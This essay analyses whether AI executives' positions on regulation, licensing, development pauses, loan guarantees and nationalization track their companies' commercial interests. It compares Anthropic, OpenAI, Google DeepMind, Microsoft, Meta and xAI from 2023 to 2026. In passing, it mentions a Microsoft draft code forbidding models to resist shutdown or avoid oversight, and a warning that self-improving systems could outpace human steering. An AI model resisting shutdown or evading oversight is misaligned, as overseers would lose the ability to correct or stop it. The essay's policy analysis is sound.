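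The September essay may have been meant for Anthropic's own employees. Over the summer, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the U.S. government to support work on tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Days before the essay, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the people building these systems believed the systems could kill everyone. A chief executive who competes for a small pool of researchers has reason to keep them happy, which would push him toward caution even while investors and the White House pushed the other way.

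The second essay came on November 30, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law with five parts. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarizes them:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
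- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety could not go ahead.

This goes well past what Altman proposed in 2023, because it would let officials stop work that no customer has seen. It also requires far more expertise than approving a finished product. Amodei would rely mainly on licensed private testers for that expertise, and whoever licenses them would need to be able to tell good testers from bad ones.

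Anthropic acted on some of the proposals without waiting. It delayed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and it stopped general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved. More than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it somewhat better evidence of real worry than OpenAI's pause, which followed a public break-in. As with OpenAI, the only account of what the company gave up comes from the company itself.

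Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted one of only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed the difference to pressure from investors. It may also be that a rule for every company would hurt Anthropic less than a rule for itself alone, because competitors couldn't overtake it while it waited. A sincere company and a calculating one would both want the general rule first. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, so investors don't seem to have thought the delay would hurt much, although the price had been volatile since the listing. Mowshowitz (2026), who wants stricter rules, commented in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it has to sacrifice something and sometimes doesn't.

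Amodei's position on state laws is harder to explain by his company's interest. A market leader about to face fifty sets of rules should want Congress to override them, as OpenAI does. Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mostly a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. This position is expensive for a newly listed company. It also goes further than the June framework, under which a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal could override state laws on the safety matters it covered, while states would keep control of issues such as child safety. However, it would cost Anthropic less than OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and many of the state laws and lawsuits concern children and consumers who talk to chatbots.

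Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have so far had "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic. He has therefore not yet had to choose between his principles and a legal provision that favors his company. The waiting period could force that choice. If it applies only to a model that beats every other company's, only the leader has to wait, and its competitors can catch up. If it applies to any model much better than its own maker's last one, every company has to wait and the leader stays ahead. Anthropic's voluntary version covers models that "advance the frontier", so it binds the leader. Whether Anthropic asks Congress to write the rule that way while it is still ahead will be better evidence of its motives than another essay.

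## Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI compared

Altman and Amodei changed their positions while the politics and their companies' fortunes were also changing, which makes the two influences hard to separate. Comparing companies at the same date removes part of that difficulty, because they all face the same president, Congress and news about AI but gain and lose from different rules. If company interests drive what executives say about government, executives at companies with different interests should say different things.

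Google sells advertising and cloud computing and owns DeepMind, the laboratory behind its Gemini models. Microsoft also sells cloud computing, and it invested heavily in OpenAI before building large models of its own. Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, and for years it gave away the weights of its main models. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and merged it with SpaceX in 2026. The AI business is now called SpaceXAI.

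| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Late 2026 (from July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Licensing: against a single AI regulator, though Hassabis wants an international auditor one day. Expertise: in existing agencies, with NIST's guidance | Licensing: against "regulatory checkpoints"; voluntary tests. Expertise: unique on national security | Licensing: Hassabis wants a test that models must pass. Expertise: to be hired by an industry-funded body |
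| Microsoft | Licensing: for, covering models and data centers. Expertise: needs a new agency | Licensing: warns of "heavy-handed" rules. Expertise: NIST adopts standards others develop | Licensing: "enforceable rules", details unclear. Expertise: little said |
| Meta | Licensing: against. Expertise: little said | Licensing: refuses to sign a European safety code. Expertise: little said | Licensing: accepts voluntary audits. Expertise: little said |
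| xAI | Licensing: Musk wants a "referee". Expertise: assumes a capable agency can exist | Licensing: signs only the safety part of the European code. Expertise: Musk helps cut federal staff | Licensing: accepts voluntary audits. Expertise: little said |
| OpenAI | Licensing: for. Expertise: partly from outside | Licensing: against prior approval. Expertise: NIST helpful, not needed | Licensing: mandatory tests, no veto. Expertise: strong on security |
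| Anthropic | Licensing: for tests that models must pass. Expertise: still to be built | Licensing: wants a transparency rule instead. Expertise: little said | Licensing: officials or licensed testers could block models. Expertise: largely from private testers |

### Who wanted licenses in 2023

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further than Altman. In May 2023 the company published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which called for a new agency to license the most capable models and the data centers that run them. The paper also proposed "safety brakes" for AI that controls power grids or water systems, like the brakes in elevators and trains. Smith repeated the case for licensing to a Senate subcommittee that September.

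A license for data centers would have cost Microsoft money, but very few competitors could have met the conditions as easily. The theory of raising rivals' costs therefore predicts the proposal. There is also a good public reason for it, because inspectors can find a huge data center much more easily than a piece of software.

Google asked for nearly the opposite a few weeks later. According to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023), it wanted to spread oversight across existing agencies, with technical guidance from NIST. NIST is not a regulator, so the central body in Google's plan would have had no power to refuse anything. Search Engine Journal reported that Google accepted that audits and certifications could be useful but warned that they would be hard to carry out.

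Google argued that bank supervisors should supervise AI in banking because they already understand banks, while Smith argued that no existing agency understands the models themselves. Each claim is reasonable within its scope. Each also suited the company making it, because Google was then trying to catch up with ChatGPT and would have lost more than Microsoft from waiting for a license. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took Google's side on principle in *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'*, complaining that regulators were treating AI products as "guilty until proven innocent".

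In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a model whose weights businesses could download. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that companies calling for regulation of AI research wanted regulatory capture. Licensing could hurt open-weight developers most, so his claim fits the explanation that executives' claims follow their companies' interests.

Musk is the exception. In March 2023 he signed the public letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that month he incorporated xAI. A pause would have let a newcomer catch up, which made his signature look self-serving. But after a closed Senate forum in September, he said AI needed a "referee", which would have supervised xAI too. In 2017, years before he founded xAI, he had also told a meeting of American governors that the government should regulate AI before something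 went wrong. By then he had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he had no AI models to sell.

### Hassabis and the company he works for

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026, had much larger ambitions for government in 2023 than Google did. He told the Guardian (Milmo (2023), *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*) that oversight could start with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. According to a summary by OODA Loop, he hoped this would be followed by "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety", modelled on European states' shared physics laboratory in Geneva. He also said there might one day be a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, "which actually audits these things".

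Each stage requires more of governments than the last. A panel needs scientists' time and a laboratory needs money, but inspectors need permission to enter companies' premises in competing countries. Hassabis put the hardest stage last, so his proposal placed no burden on Google in 2023.

By February 2025 Hassabis was less hopeful. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign a statement at an AI summit in Paris, and he said that agreeing on international rules "seems to be very difficult for the world to do", adding, "Just look at climate" (Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025)). In 2023 he had held up the climate panel as the place to start. His opinion of governments fell after a public event that concerned governments, as the learning explanation predicts. But someone who says that rules must be international, and that international rules are nearly impossible,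 has given a reason to have no rules, which Google could accept.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), the company's own submission to the White House a month later, said that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models, as OpenAI did that month, and for federal testing to stay voluntary. It also said that governments should generally not put "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of models. That last statement comes from a passage on foreign regulation, but its wording is general.

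The filing also makes it possible to compare Google's opinions of several agencies at once:

- NIST and the Commerce Department can lead on testing, and the government has "unique expertise" in national security, including nuclear and biological threats.
- The patent office makes many mistakes. Google cites a study that put its error rate at nearly 40% for software-related patents, and asks for better access to the process for challenging bad patents and continued staffing of the board that runs it.
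- The system for approving cloud services for government use is a "labyrinth".
- The bureau that controls exports needs more resources and better technology.

Google is a frequent target of patent lawsuits, sells cloud services to the government and wants its exports approved quickly. Its opinion of each agency matches what it wants from that agency. Some of Google's complaints are probably correct, and it supports its patent figure with a study that readers can look up. But it gave its warmest praise to officials whose work would be voluntary for Google.

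Hassabis, meanwhile, had kept talking about slowing down. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would favor a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed. He said, "I think so" (New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026)). That answer didn't require Google DeepMind to slow down unless every other company agreed to pause too.

In July he proposed something more specific. The model for Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, was no longer the IAEA but the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the eye of a federal agency. The plan works in stages:

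1. The United States sets up a standards body, paid for mostly by the industry so that it can afford top researchers and computing power.
2. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that scores above the threshold counts as frontier, whether it is open or closed, American or foreign.
3. Companies voluntarily hand over such models up to 30 days before release.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, models must pass them before anyone can release them in the United States.
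5. If the dangers grow, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

Step 4 is pre-release approval. Sixteen months earlier, Google told the White House it wanted testing to be voluntary. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, because a checkpoint on release differs from one on development, but they support different approaches to oversight.

Hassabis's plan implies that Washington has legal authority and some secret knowledge but can't hire enough good testers at civil-service pay. Industry money would solve that problem but make the testing body depend on the companies it judged, and Stigler would have expected that to lead to regulatory capture. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the body's board. He also wanted it to develop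 its own secret tests eventually, but at first it would consult the companies when writing its tests.

Google's commercial position makes the plan harder to explain by self-interest. Its models were about six months behind the best in coding, according to a Semafor report that the Chinese news site ifeng relayed in August, and Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, mentions delayed models and a run of departures. A company that is behind would be hurt by a compulsory test, and it may gain from a slowdown only if the leaders have to wait while it keeps working. Hassabis's plan also had some prospect of becoming law. He said the administration's reaction was "very positive", and two months later Senate negotiators wanted to give the federal government the power to block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

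Hassabis may not have been speaking for Google. He published the plan as an essay under his own name, and three weeks later he gave up running DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. People who knew his thinking told Semafor that he had been considering the move for at least a year. An executive who is leaving product management has less reason to protect the product, so the essay is better evidence of what Hassabis believes but worse evidence of what Google would accept.

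In September, he and Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down but made no commitments like those of Anthropic and OpenAI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An endorsement without a commitment carries little risk, but this one carried some. Within a week, four subscribers to AI chatbots filed a proposed class action accusing Google, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and OpenAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown. Given that legal risk, a careful lawyer would have advised both men against making commitments.

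### Microsoft after licensing

Smith had dropped licensing from his message by January 2025. In *The Golden Opportunity for American AI*, published 17 days before Trump's inauguration, he wrote that the country must not slow its companies with "heavy-handed regulations". Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers that financial year. With that much committed, a requirement to get a license to run a data center had become a risk to Microsoft as well as a barrier to its rivals.

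The election and the spending came at the same time, so interest and political audience both explain the change. But at the May 2025 hearing where Altman called prior approval disastrous, Smith said it would help the industry if the federal government led on product safety and pre-release reviews. Microsoft sold access to many other companies' models as well as its own, and a federal review that everyone recognized would have spared it some of the work of vouching for them. That may be why Smith was less worried about reviews.

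In 2026 Microsoft's leaders talked mostly about what companies should do. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that businesses should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). His argument was about control inside a company, not about government. The advice suits Microsoft, which sells software for managing insider risk, but it is also sensible for businesses that give AI agents access to their files.

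Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI laboratory, said in November that enforceable rules mattered more than trying to time the arrival of superintelligence (EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future*). Microsoft was writing rules for its own models, in a draft code that would forbid them to resist shutdown or avoid oversight. It was not among the six companies whose leaders signed the White House accord in September.

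### Meta's open models and its closed ones

In his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that outsiders can inspect open models and find their faults, and that large institutions can hold off smaller criminals who use the same models because they have more computing power. He also argued that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, because spies could steal them. This last argument is pessimistic about state capacity, since it assumes that neither the companies nor the American government can keep the models secure.

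Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away did not hurt its revenue as it would hurt a closed company's. He gave this as one reason "several closed providers consistently lobby governments against open source". He was attributing his rivals' lobbying partly to their commercial interests, and by his own account Meta's support for open models fit its interests too.

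In July 2025 he wrote in another letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights.

Meta's objections to regulation did not fade at once as it closed its models, though they should have if its only reason was that nobody can recall an open model. In the same month as the 2025 letter, Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. All six companies decided within a few weeks, and Meta, the one most committed to open weights, was the only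 one to refuse the code entirely. But Meta's long history of fights with European regulators would explain the refusal just as well.

Meta's tone softened after it closed its models. At the White House in September 2026, Zuckerberg said that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay on November 22 that systems that build their own successors could outpace people's ability to steer them. Wang previously ran Scale AI, which the government's AI Safety Institute chose in 2025 to evaluate models on its behalf.

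The change fits Meta's interests, but it is small. Meta accepted voluntary audits alongside five other companies, at the request of a president none of them wanted to offend, and Wang's warning was about AI systems rather than officials. Before and after the change, Zuckerberg and Wang said little about whether a regulator could do the job well, and argued instead about whether it should try.

### Musk, SB 1047 and the cost-cutting body

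On August 26, 2024, Musk wrote on X that SB 1047 was "a tough call" but that California should "probably pass" it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. The legislature passed it two days later, so it had a real chance of passing when Musk endorsed it.

The bill would have covered xAI, which was building a data center in Memphis to train models large enough to qualify, so in that respect Musk was speaking against his interest. But he had sued OpenAI again earlier the same month, and he may have been willing to accept a rule that burdened xAI if it also burdened OpenAI. xAI also trailed the leading companies and might have expected them to face lawsuits and enforcement first.

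Suppose the probability that Musk would endorse the bill was 0.3 if he was guided only by interest, given those side benefits, and 0.8 if he was guided by conviction. Someone who had thought the two motives equally likely should think conviction 73% likely after his endorsement. These figures are invented, but raising the 0.3 to 0.5 would still leave conviction above 60%. His 2017 warning to the governors also supports conviction, because he gave it long before he had a reason to handicap OpenAI.

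Musk's record in government is harder to reconcile with wanting a referee. From January to May 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump created to cut federal spending and staff. In February, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to lay off about 500 people, which threatened the AI Safety Institute inside it. The cuts that followed were smaller. In April, the Financial Times reported that layoffs had fallen heavily on a small office that oversees self-driving cars. Musk's company Tesla makes cars that need the office's approval.

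Cutting staff is stronger evidence than a remark to reporters, but it doesn't prove that Musk was weakening his own regulators, because the layoffs hit recently hired staff hardest and the office was new. A person can also believe both that government is bloated and that AI needs a small, expert regulator. Still, Musk had the best opportunity of any AI executive to strengthen the government's ability to test models, and there is no sign that he used it.

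xAI has since fought one rule in court, suing California at the end of 2025 over a law that makes AI companies disclose information about their training data. In September 2026 Musk signed the White House accord, and in November he endorsed Wang's warning. He has not said in either year who the referee should be.

### What six companies can show

In 2023, four of the six companies took positions on licensing that matched their interests. OpenAI and Microsoft, which were ahead, wanted licenses, while Google and Meta, which were behind or giving models away, did not. Anthropic and xAI were exceptions because they were small but wanted strict oversight.

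Four matches out of six is weak evidence for the prediction. If each company had chosen its position by tossing a coin, four or more would have matched it 34% of the time, five or more 11% of the time, and all six 2% of the time. With so few companies, only a perfect score would be hard to explain by luck.

Company interests appear to fit the 2025 column better than the 2023 one, but the change of president is a better explanation for it. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta all had large investments to protect, and all resisted new obligations. Anthropic doesn't fit, because it opposed a ban on state laws even though the ban would have helped it, and xAI is a mixed case. The four companies that fit had disagreed in 2023, and their commercial positions still differed in 2025, yet they began to agree just as the new president took office.

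By late 2026 they had diverged again. OpenAI's refusal of a veto fits its interest, as does Musk's and Meta's support for measures that required little of them. Hassabis's compulsory test doesn't fit the interest of a company that was behind. Anthropic's call for a power to block can't be judged either way, because a market leader may gain or lose from one. Microsoft's "enforceable rules" can't be judged either, because nobody can estimate how rules without any content would affect the company.

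The table's eighteen pieces of evidence are not independent, because a company's 2025 position depends partly on its 2023 position and the companies respond to one another. Musk is feuding with Altman, and Zuckerberg wrote his 2024 letter partly against rivals with closed models, so some of their disagreements may come from competition for attention, staff and customers. Whoever fills in the "interest" side of such a table usually already knows what the executive said, so it is tempting to find an interest that matches.

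A founder's beliefs may also have shaped the company's commercial interests, rather than the reverse. Musk's fear of AI and Hassabis's wish for a scientific collaboration both predate the commercial race. A comparison of six companies can therefore show an association between commercial position and opinions about government, but not that one causes the other.

Comparing statements from within Google is cleaner than comparing rival companies, because Hassabis and Google's lobbyists had the same employer. In February 2025 Hassabis warned that the race made AI harder to keep safe, and in March Google told the White House that policymakers worried too much about risk. The company's commercial interest was the same in both months, so it can't explain the difference. The two speakers had different jobs and audiences, and a company may find it useful for a scientist to warn publicly about risk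 while its policy office asks for light regulation.

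## Statements on nationalization, public stakes and loan guarantees

Altman told senators in May 2025 that requiring prior approval for AI models would be disastrous, but ten months later he said a government project might have been a better way to build the most advanced AI. An executive who doubts that officials can judge a model should doubt even more that they could build one. Amodei wants officials to be able to block models and finds it strange that private companies make them, but he opposes a government takeover.

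People use the word "nationalization" for several arrangements that ask different things of the state and give different things to the company.

| Arrangement | What the state has to do well | What the company gets | Who decides what to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state ownership | Hire and keep researchers, run a laboratory, resist misusing it | A price for its owners, perhaps a low one | The state |
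| Public equity stake | Hold shares and pay out the returns | Goodwill, and a government that profits when it does | The company, unless the shares carry enough votes |
| Compulsory order | Know what to demand, and stay within the law | A customer it can't refuse | The company, outside the order |
| State-owned computing centers | Buy chips and power in time, and run them | A large customer for its models | The company |
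| Loan guarantee | Judge how likely the borrower is to fail | Bigger and cheaper loans | The company |

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders first, and Title III lets the government pay for industrial capacity. In October 2025, OpenAI suggested using Title III to fund manufacturers. A few months later, the Pentagon threatened to use the act to impose its contract terms on Anthropic.

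### The loan guarantees of November 2025

On November 5, 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government guarantee "can really drop the cost of the financing" for chips and data centers. She said it would also let companies borrow more against their own investment. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she answered, "Exactly" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*).

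A guarantee is a promise that the government will repay the lenders if the borrower can't. Suppose, using invented figures, that a data center costs $10 billion. Without a guarantee, lenders might advance $6 billion at 9%, so the owner pays $540 million a year in interest. With one, they might advance $8 billion at 5%, which costs $400 million a year. The owner puts in $2 billion less and pays $140 million a year less in interest. If the owner has a 10% chance of defaulting and leaving equipment worth $3 billion, the guarantee costs taxpayers $500 million on average.

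After heavy criticism, Friar wrote on LinkedIn the same day that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop* found this hard to reconcile with her original remarks, which seemed quite explicit in context. The next day, Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). He added that governments should not pick winners or losers, and that if OpenAI made mistakes it couldn't fix, "we should fail" (Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*).

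Friar's remark was close to proposals OpenAI had already made in writing. According to PYMNTS, an OpenAI white paper that September had recommended federal loan guarantees to help AI firms buy American-made chips. On October 27, Lehane (2025) asked the White House for grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers. He also asked it to work with Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers.

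Altman said the tax credit was "super different" from loan guarantees to OpenAI. The two do differ, but the credit could cost taxpayers more. It is worth 35% of what a company invests, so a company could receive $3.5 billion for a $10 billion data center if the whole cost qualified. That is seven times the average cost of the guarantee in the example, and the government would pay it whether or not the data center succeeded. Guarantees are more dangerous in a crash, when many of them would fall due at once. Altman turned down the support that looks most like a bailout, but his company kept asking for the tax credit.

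In January 2026, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Altman to ask what help OpenAI would accept. Warren (2026) pointed out that he had refused guarantees for OpenAI's data centers but not for the AI industry as a whole, which would also have helped OpenAI. She calculated that the company's $1.4 trillion in spending commitments exceeded its likely revenue by up to $300 billion. Her figure leaves out the $90 billion OpenAI expected to earn in 2026 and 2027, but it also assumes that all later revenue would go toward the commitments, leaving nothing for other expenses such as staff. OpenAI therefore had a reason to want cheaper borrowing.

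Warren had gone further in a November letter to the White House, published by the Senate Banking Committee. She suggested that OpenAI might be pursuing "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself with the federal government" and the wider economy, so that the government would have to help it. She had little evidence that this was deliberate, since a company that borrows heavily through its partners becomes hard to let fail whether or not it planned to.

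Altman's statement that OpenAI should be allowed to fail was against the company's interest, because lenders who believed him would charge it more. But he made the statement a day after the uproar, when defending guarantees would also have hurt the company. The statement would also do little to prevent a rescue, since a government that feared a financial crisis could step in anyway.

### A government project and government computers

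In the same November post, Altman said it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure, provided they also received the profits. He proposed a national reserve of computing power.

In March 2026, Altman and OpenAI's head of national security partnerships took questions on X about military work. Altman wrote that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Cassel in *Sam Altman wonders*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Altman thought such a project unlikely, but called a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important".

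OpenAI's next written request was for government computers. On May 26, Lehane (2026) urged congressional leaders to address a shortage of "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers and energy for national security work. He said this supply should be "available under government control" and compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil store. His example was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers had run OpenAI's o3 model.

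Unlike a petroleum reserve, which is useful no matter who produced the oil, a government computing center is useful for frontier work only if it has a frontier model to run, and OpenAI sells one. The state would pay for machines that lose value quickly, while OpenAI would keep the model and gain a customer. Altman's support for public ownership of infrastructure is therefore weak evidence that he trusts the state with AI. Lehane's complaint that the government had underinvested may still be correct. He cited a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI.

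### Donated shares, the Sanders bill and Sacks

In a New York Times op-ed on June 1, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, promoted his bill to give the federal government a 50 percent stake in the leading AI companies. He wanted the public to share the profits and the government to be able to block decisions that could harm Americans.

Trump told reporters that Friday that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "It would be a beautiful thing," he said, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reported that the talks were about companies voluntarily handing over shares, with the returns perhaps going to households as dividends. Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026)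 reported on June 22 that Trump was still pursuing it.

Senator Sanders and Altman proposed very different things under similar names. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, half the company would be worth about $3,600 for each American household. A 5% donation, a size chosen only for comparison, would be worth about $360. The Sanders bill would also give the government power over company decisions, which a donated stake would do only if it carried enough votes.

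A company might give away shares for protection. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. If a company's owners see a 20% chance that Congress will take half of their shares, they will keep 90% of their shares on average. Donating 5% now leaves them better off if it cuts that chance to about 10% or less.

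Donated shares might also soften regulation. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) lists the objection that the government would profit from the companies it regulates. A safety rule that cut a company's value by $10 billion would cost the government $500 million if it held a 5% stake and $5 billion if it held 50%. The larger stake would give officials more power to make the company safer, but also a stronger financial reason not to use that power.

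Anthropic doesn't fit Zuckerman's suggestion well. Trump said he had spoken to all the companies, but a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic was not in talks about giving the government shares, Tech Times reported. If so, the company passed up the insurance while preparing to list its shares, although its poor relations with the White House may have made the offer unattractive.

David Sacks opposed the Sanders bill, although he wrote that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax" on chief executives who had frightened the public. He warned that a government that owned AI could use it to rewrite history, watch Americans and withhold benefits from those who disobeyed, and he expected conservatives to be among the targets. He doubted the government's restraint rather than its competence, and a more competent government would be better able to carry out the abuses he feared.

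Sacks had also written in November 2025, while he was still Trump's AI adviser, that there would be "no federal bailout of AI". He has opposed both government money and government ownership, which makes him more consistent than OpenAI. Both positions suit a technology investor, because guarantees and public stakes would mostly favor the largest companies.

### Amodei on private development

In a June 2026 interview, Bloomberg asked Amodei why the government shouldn't take over Anthropic. He answered that nearly every major technology had come from government or with its help, and that he would not have chosen to leave AI mainly to private companies. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*, he opposed a full takeover because he feared either companies or the government holding the technology. But in the extended version of the interview, *Inside the Mind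 of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that Anthropic operated in a free enterprise system and "there's nothing wrong with this."

His history is right about nuclear power and spaceflight but less accurate about the telephone, the car and electric light, which came mostly from private inventors. It still makes sense to say that AI resembles nuclear technology more than it resembles the car.

Amodei's answer to why the state shouldn't be in charge also relied on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body that can appoint and remove most of the board and so could remove him. The trust may restrain the company, but it is a private check, and no voter or official chooses its members.

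In September, Anthropic's CEO said it had always been "very strange" that a private company was building AI. *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he preferred joint governance to sole government control. This was consistent with what he said in June and with the discomfort he expressed the previous November about a few executives making the decisions.

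Interest explains part of Amodei's position, since a takeover would have left Anthropic's owners with little to sell just before the company listed its shares. But he was also asking for the government to be able to block Anthropic's models, and he was in a dispute with the administration over military use. He asked for the state to have a veto but not ownership, which is what a person who feared abuse of power by both the government and the companies would want.

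### The case for public ownership

The outsiders who want nationalization are more specific about how it would work. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan E. Sanders argue that the market might reject the leading AI companies even though their products are useful. They reason that models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, that competing models are much alike, and that open and Chinese models follow a few months behind. Companies may therefore never have time to earn back what they spend.

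If OpenAI and Anthropic failed, Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. Research and product work would go to public laboratories like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress. Computing would become a utility, like water or electricity, with local or regional owners and regulated fees. They note that Congress already manages $200 billion of research spending, and that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories.

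Pay is the weakest part of the plan. Schneier and Sanders want it in line with the civil service, whose main pay scale stops at about $200,000. Warren's letter cites a report that OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee. Schneier and Sanders say unhappy staff can leave, if any private laboratory can still afford them. But Google and Meta could use their large advertising profits to keep hiring even if the market rejected OpenAI and Anthropic. The government might then get the buildings and existing models but lose the staff.

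Schneier and Sanders do not answer Sacks either. They expect public models to follow "democratic values", which assumes that the officials in charge would do so too. They also cite telecommunications as a success for public institutions, though much telecommunications research came from Bell Labs, part of a government-regulated private monopoly. That arrangement is closer to the joint governance Amodei favors than to their plan.

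Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants to nationalize AI companies without waiting for the market. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Readers mistook this for a bailout, so in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) he proposed giving the owners "$20 and bus fare".

Nationalization can punish the owners or rescue them, depending on the price. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, so Ackerman's price would fail in court while the shares were worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Schneier and Sanders avoid this problem by waiting for a crash, when a fair price would be low. But the owners would also be most eager to sell then, and even a modest payment might be a bailout.

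Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects to all such plans. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that every technological revolution brings calls for central control, always with the same argument. That is a fair reason for caution, but the argument for central control has sometimes been right, as with nuclear weapons, which few people want private companies to own.

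### Money, control and costless regret

OpenAI's letter of October 2025 is a good place to check whether executives doubt the state's competence more when it seeks control than when it offers money, because the letter covers both. Lehane wanted the government to "step back" from energy rules and "lean in" by investing in manufacturing. He complained of a "regulatory chokehold" and cited a transmission line that had taken 13 years to complete. But he did not question whether officials could choose the right manufacturers to support.

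Part of this is reasonable, because issuing permits and giving out money take different abilities. Issuing permits takes speed, and anyone can check the 13-year figure. Paying a tax credit takes very little judgment. But officials who give out grants and loan guarantees have to decide which firms deserve them, and ten days after the letter Altman wrote that governments should not pick winners or losers.

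The pattern doesn't hold for everything OpenAI said. Between May 26 and June 5, 2026, the company asked for government-controlled computers and opposed a government veto over models, while Altman discussed public shares with officials. OpenAI was willing to let the state own a lot, as long as the company decided what to release. That position fits its interest better than a simple preference for money over control. Anthropic wanted nearly the reverse, a government with a veto and no shares, so the pattern doesn't describe the industry.

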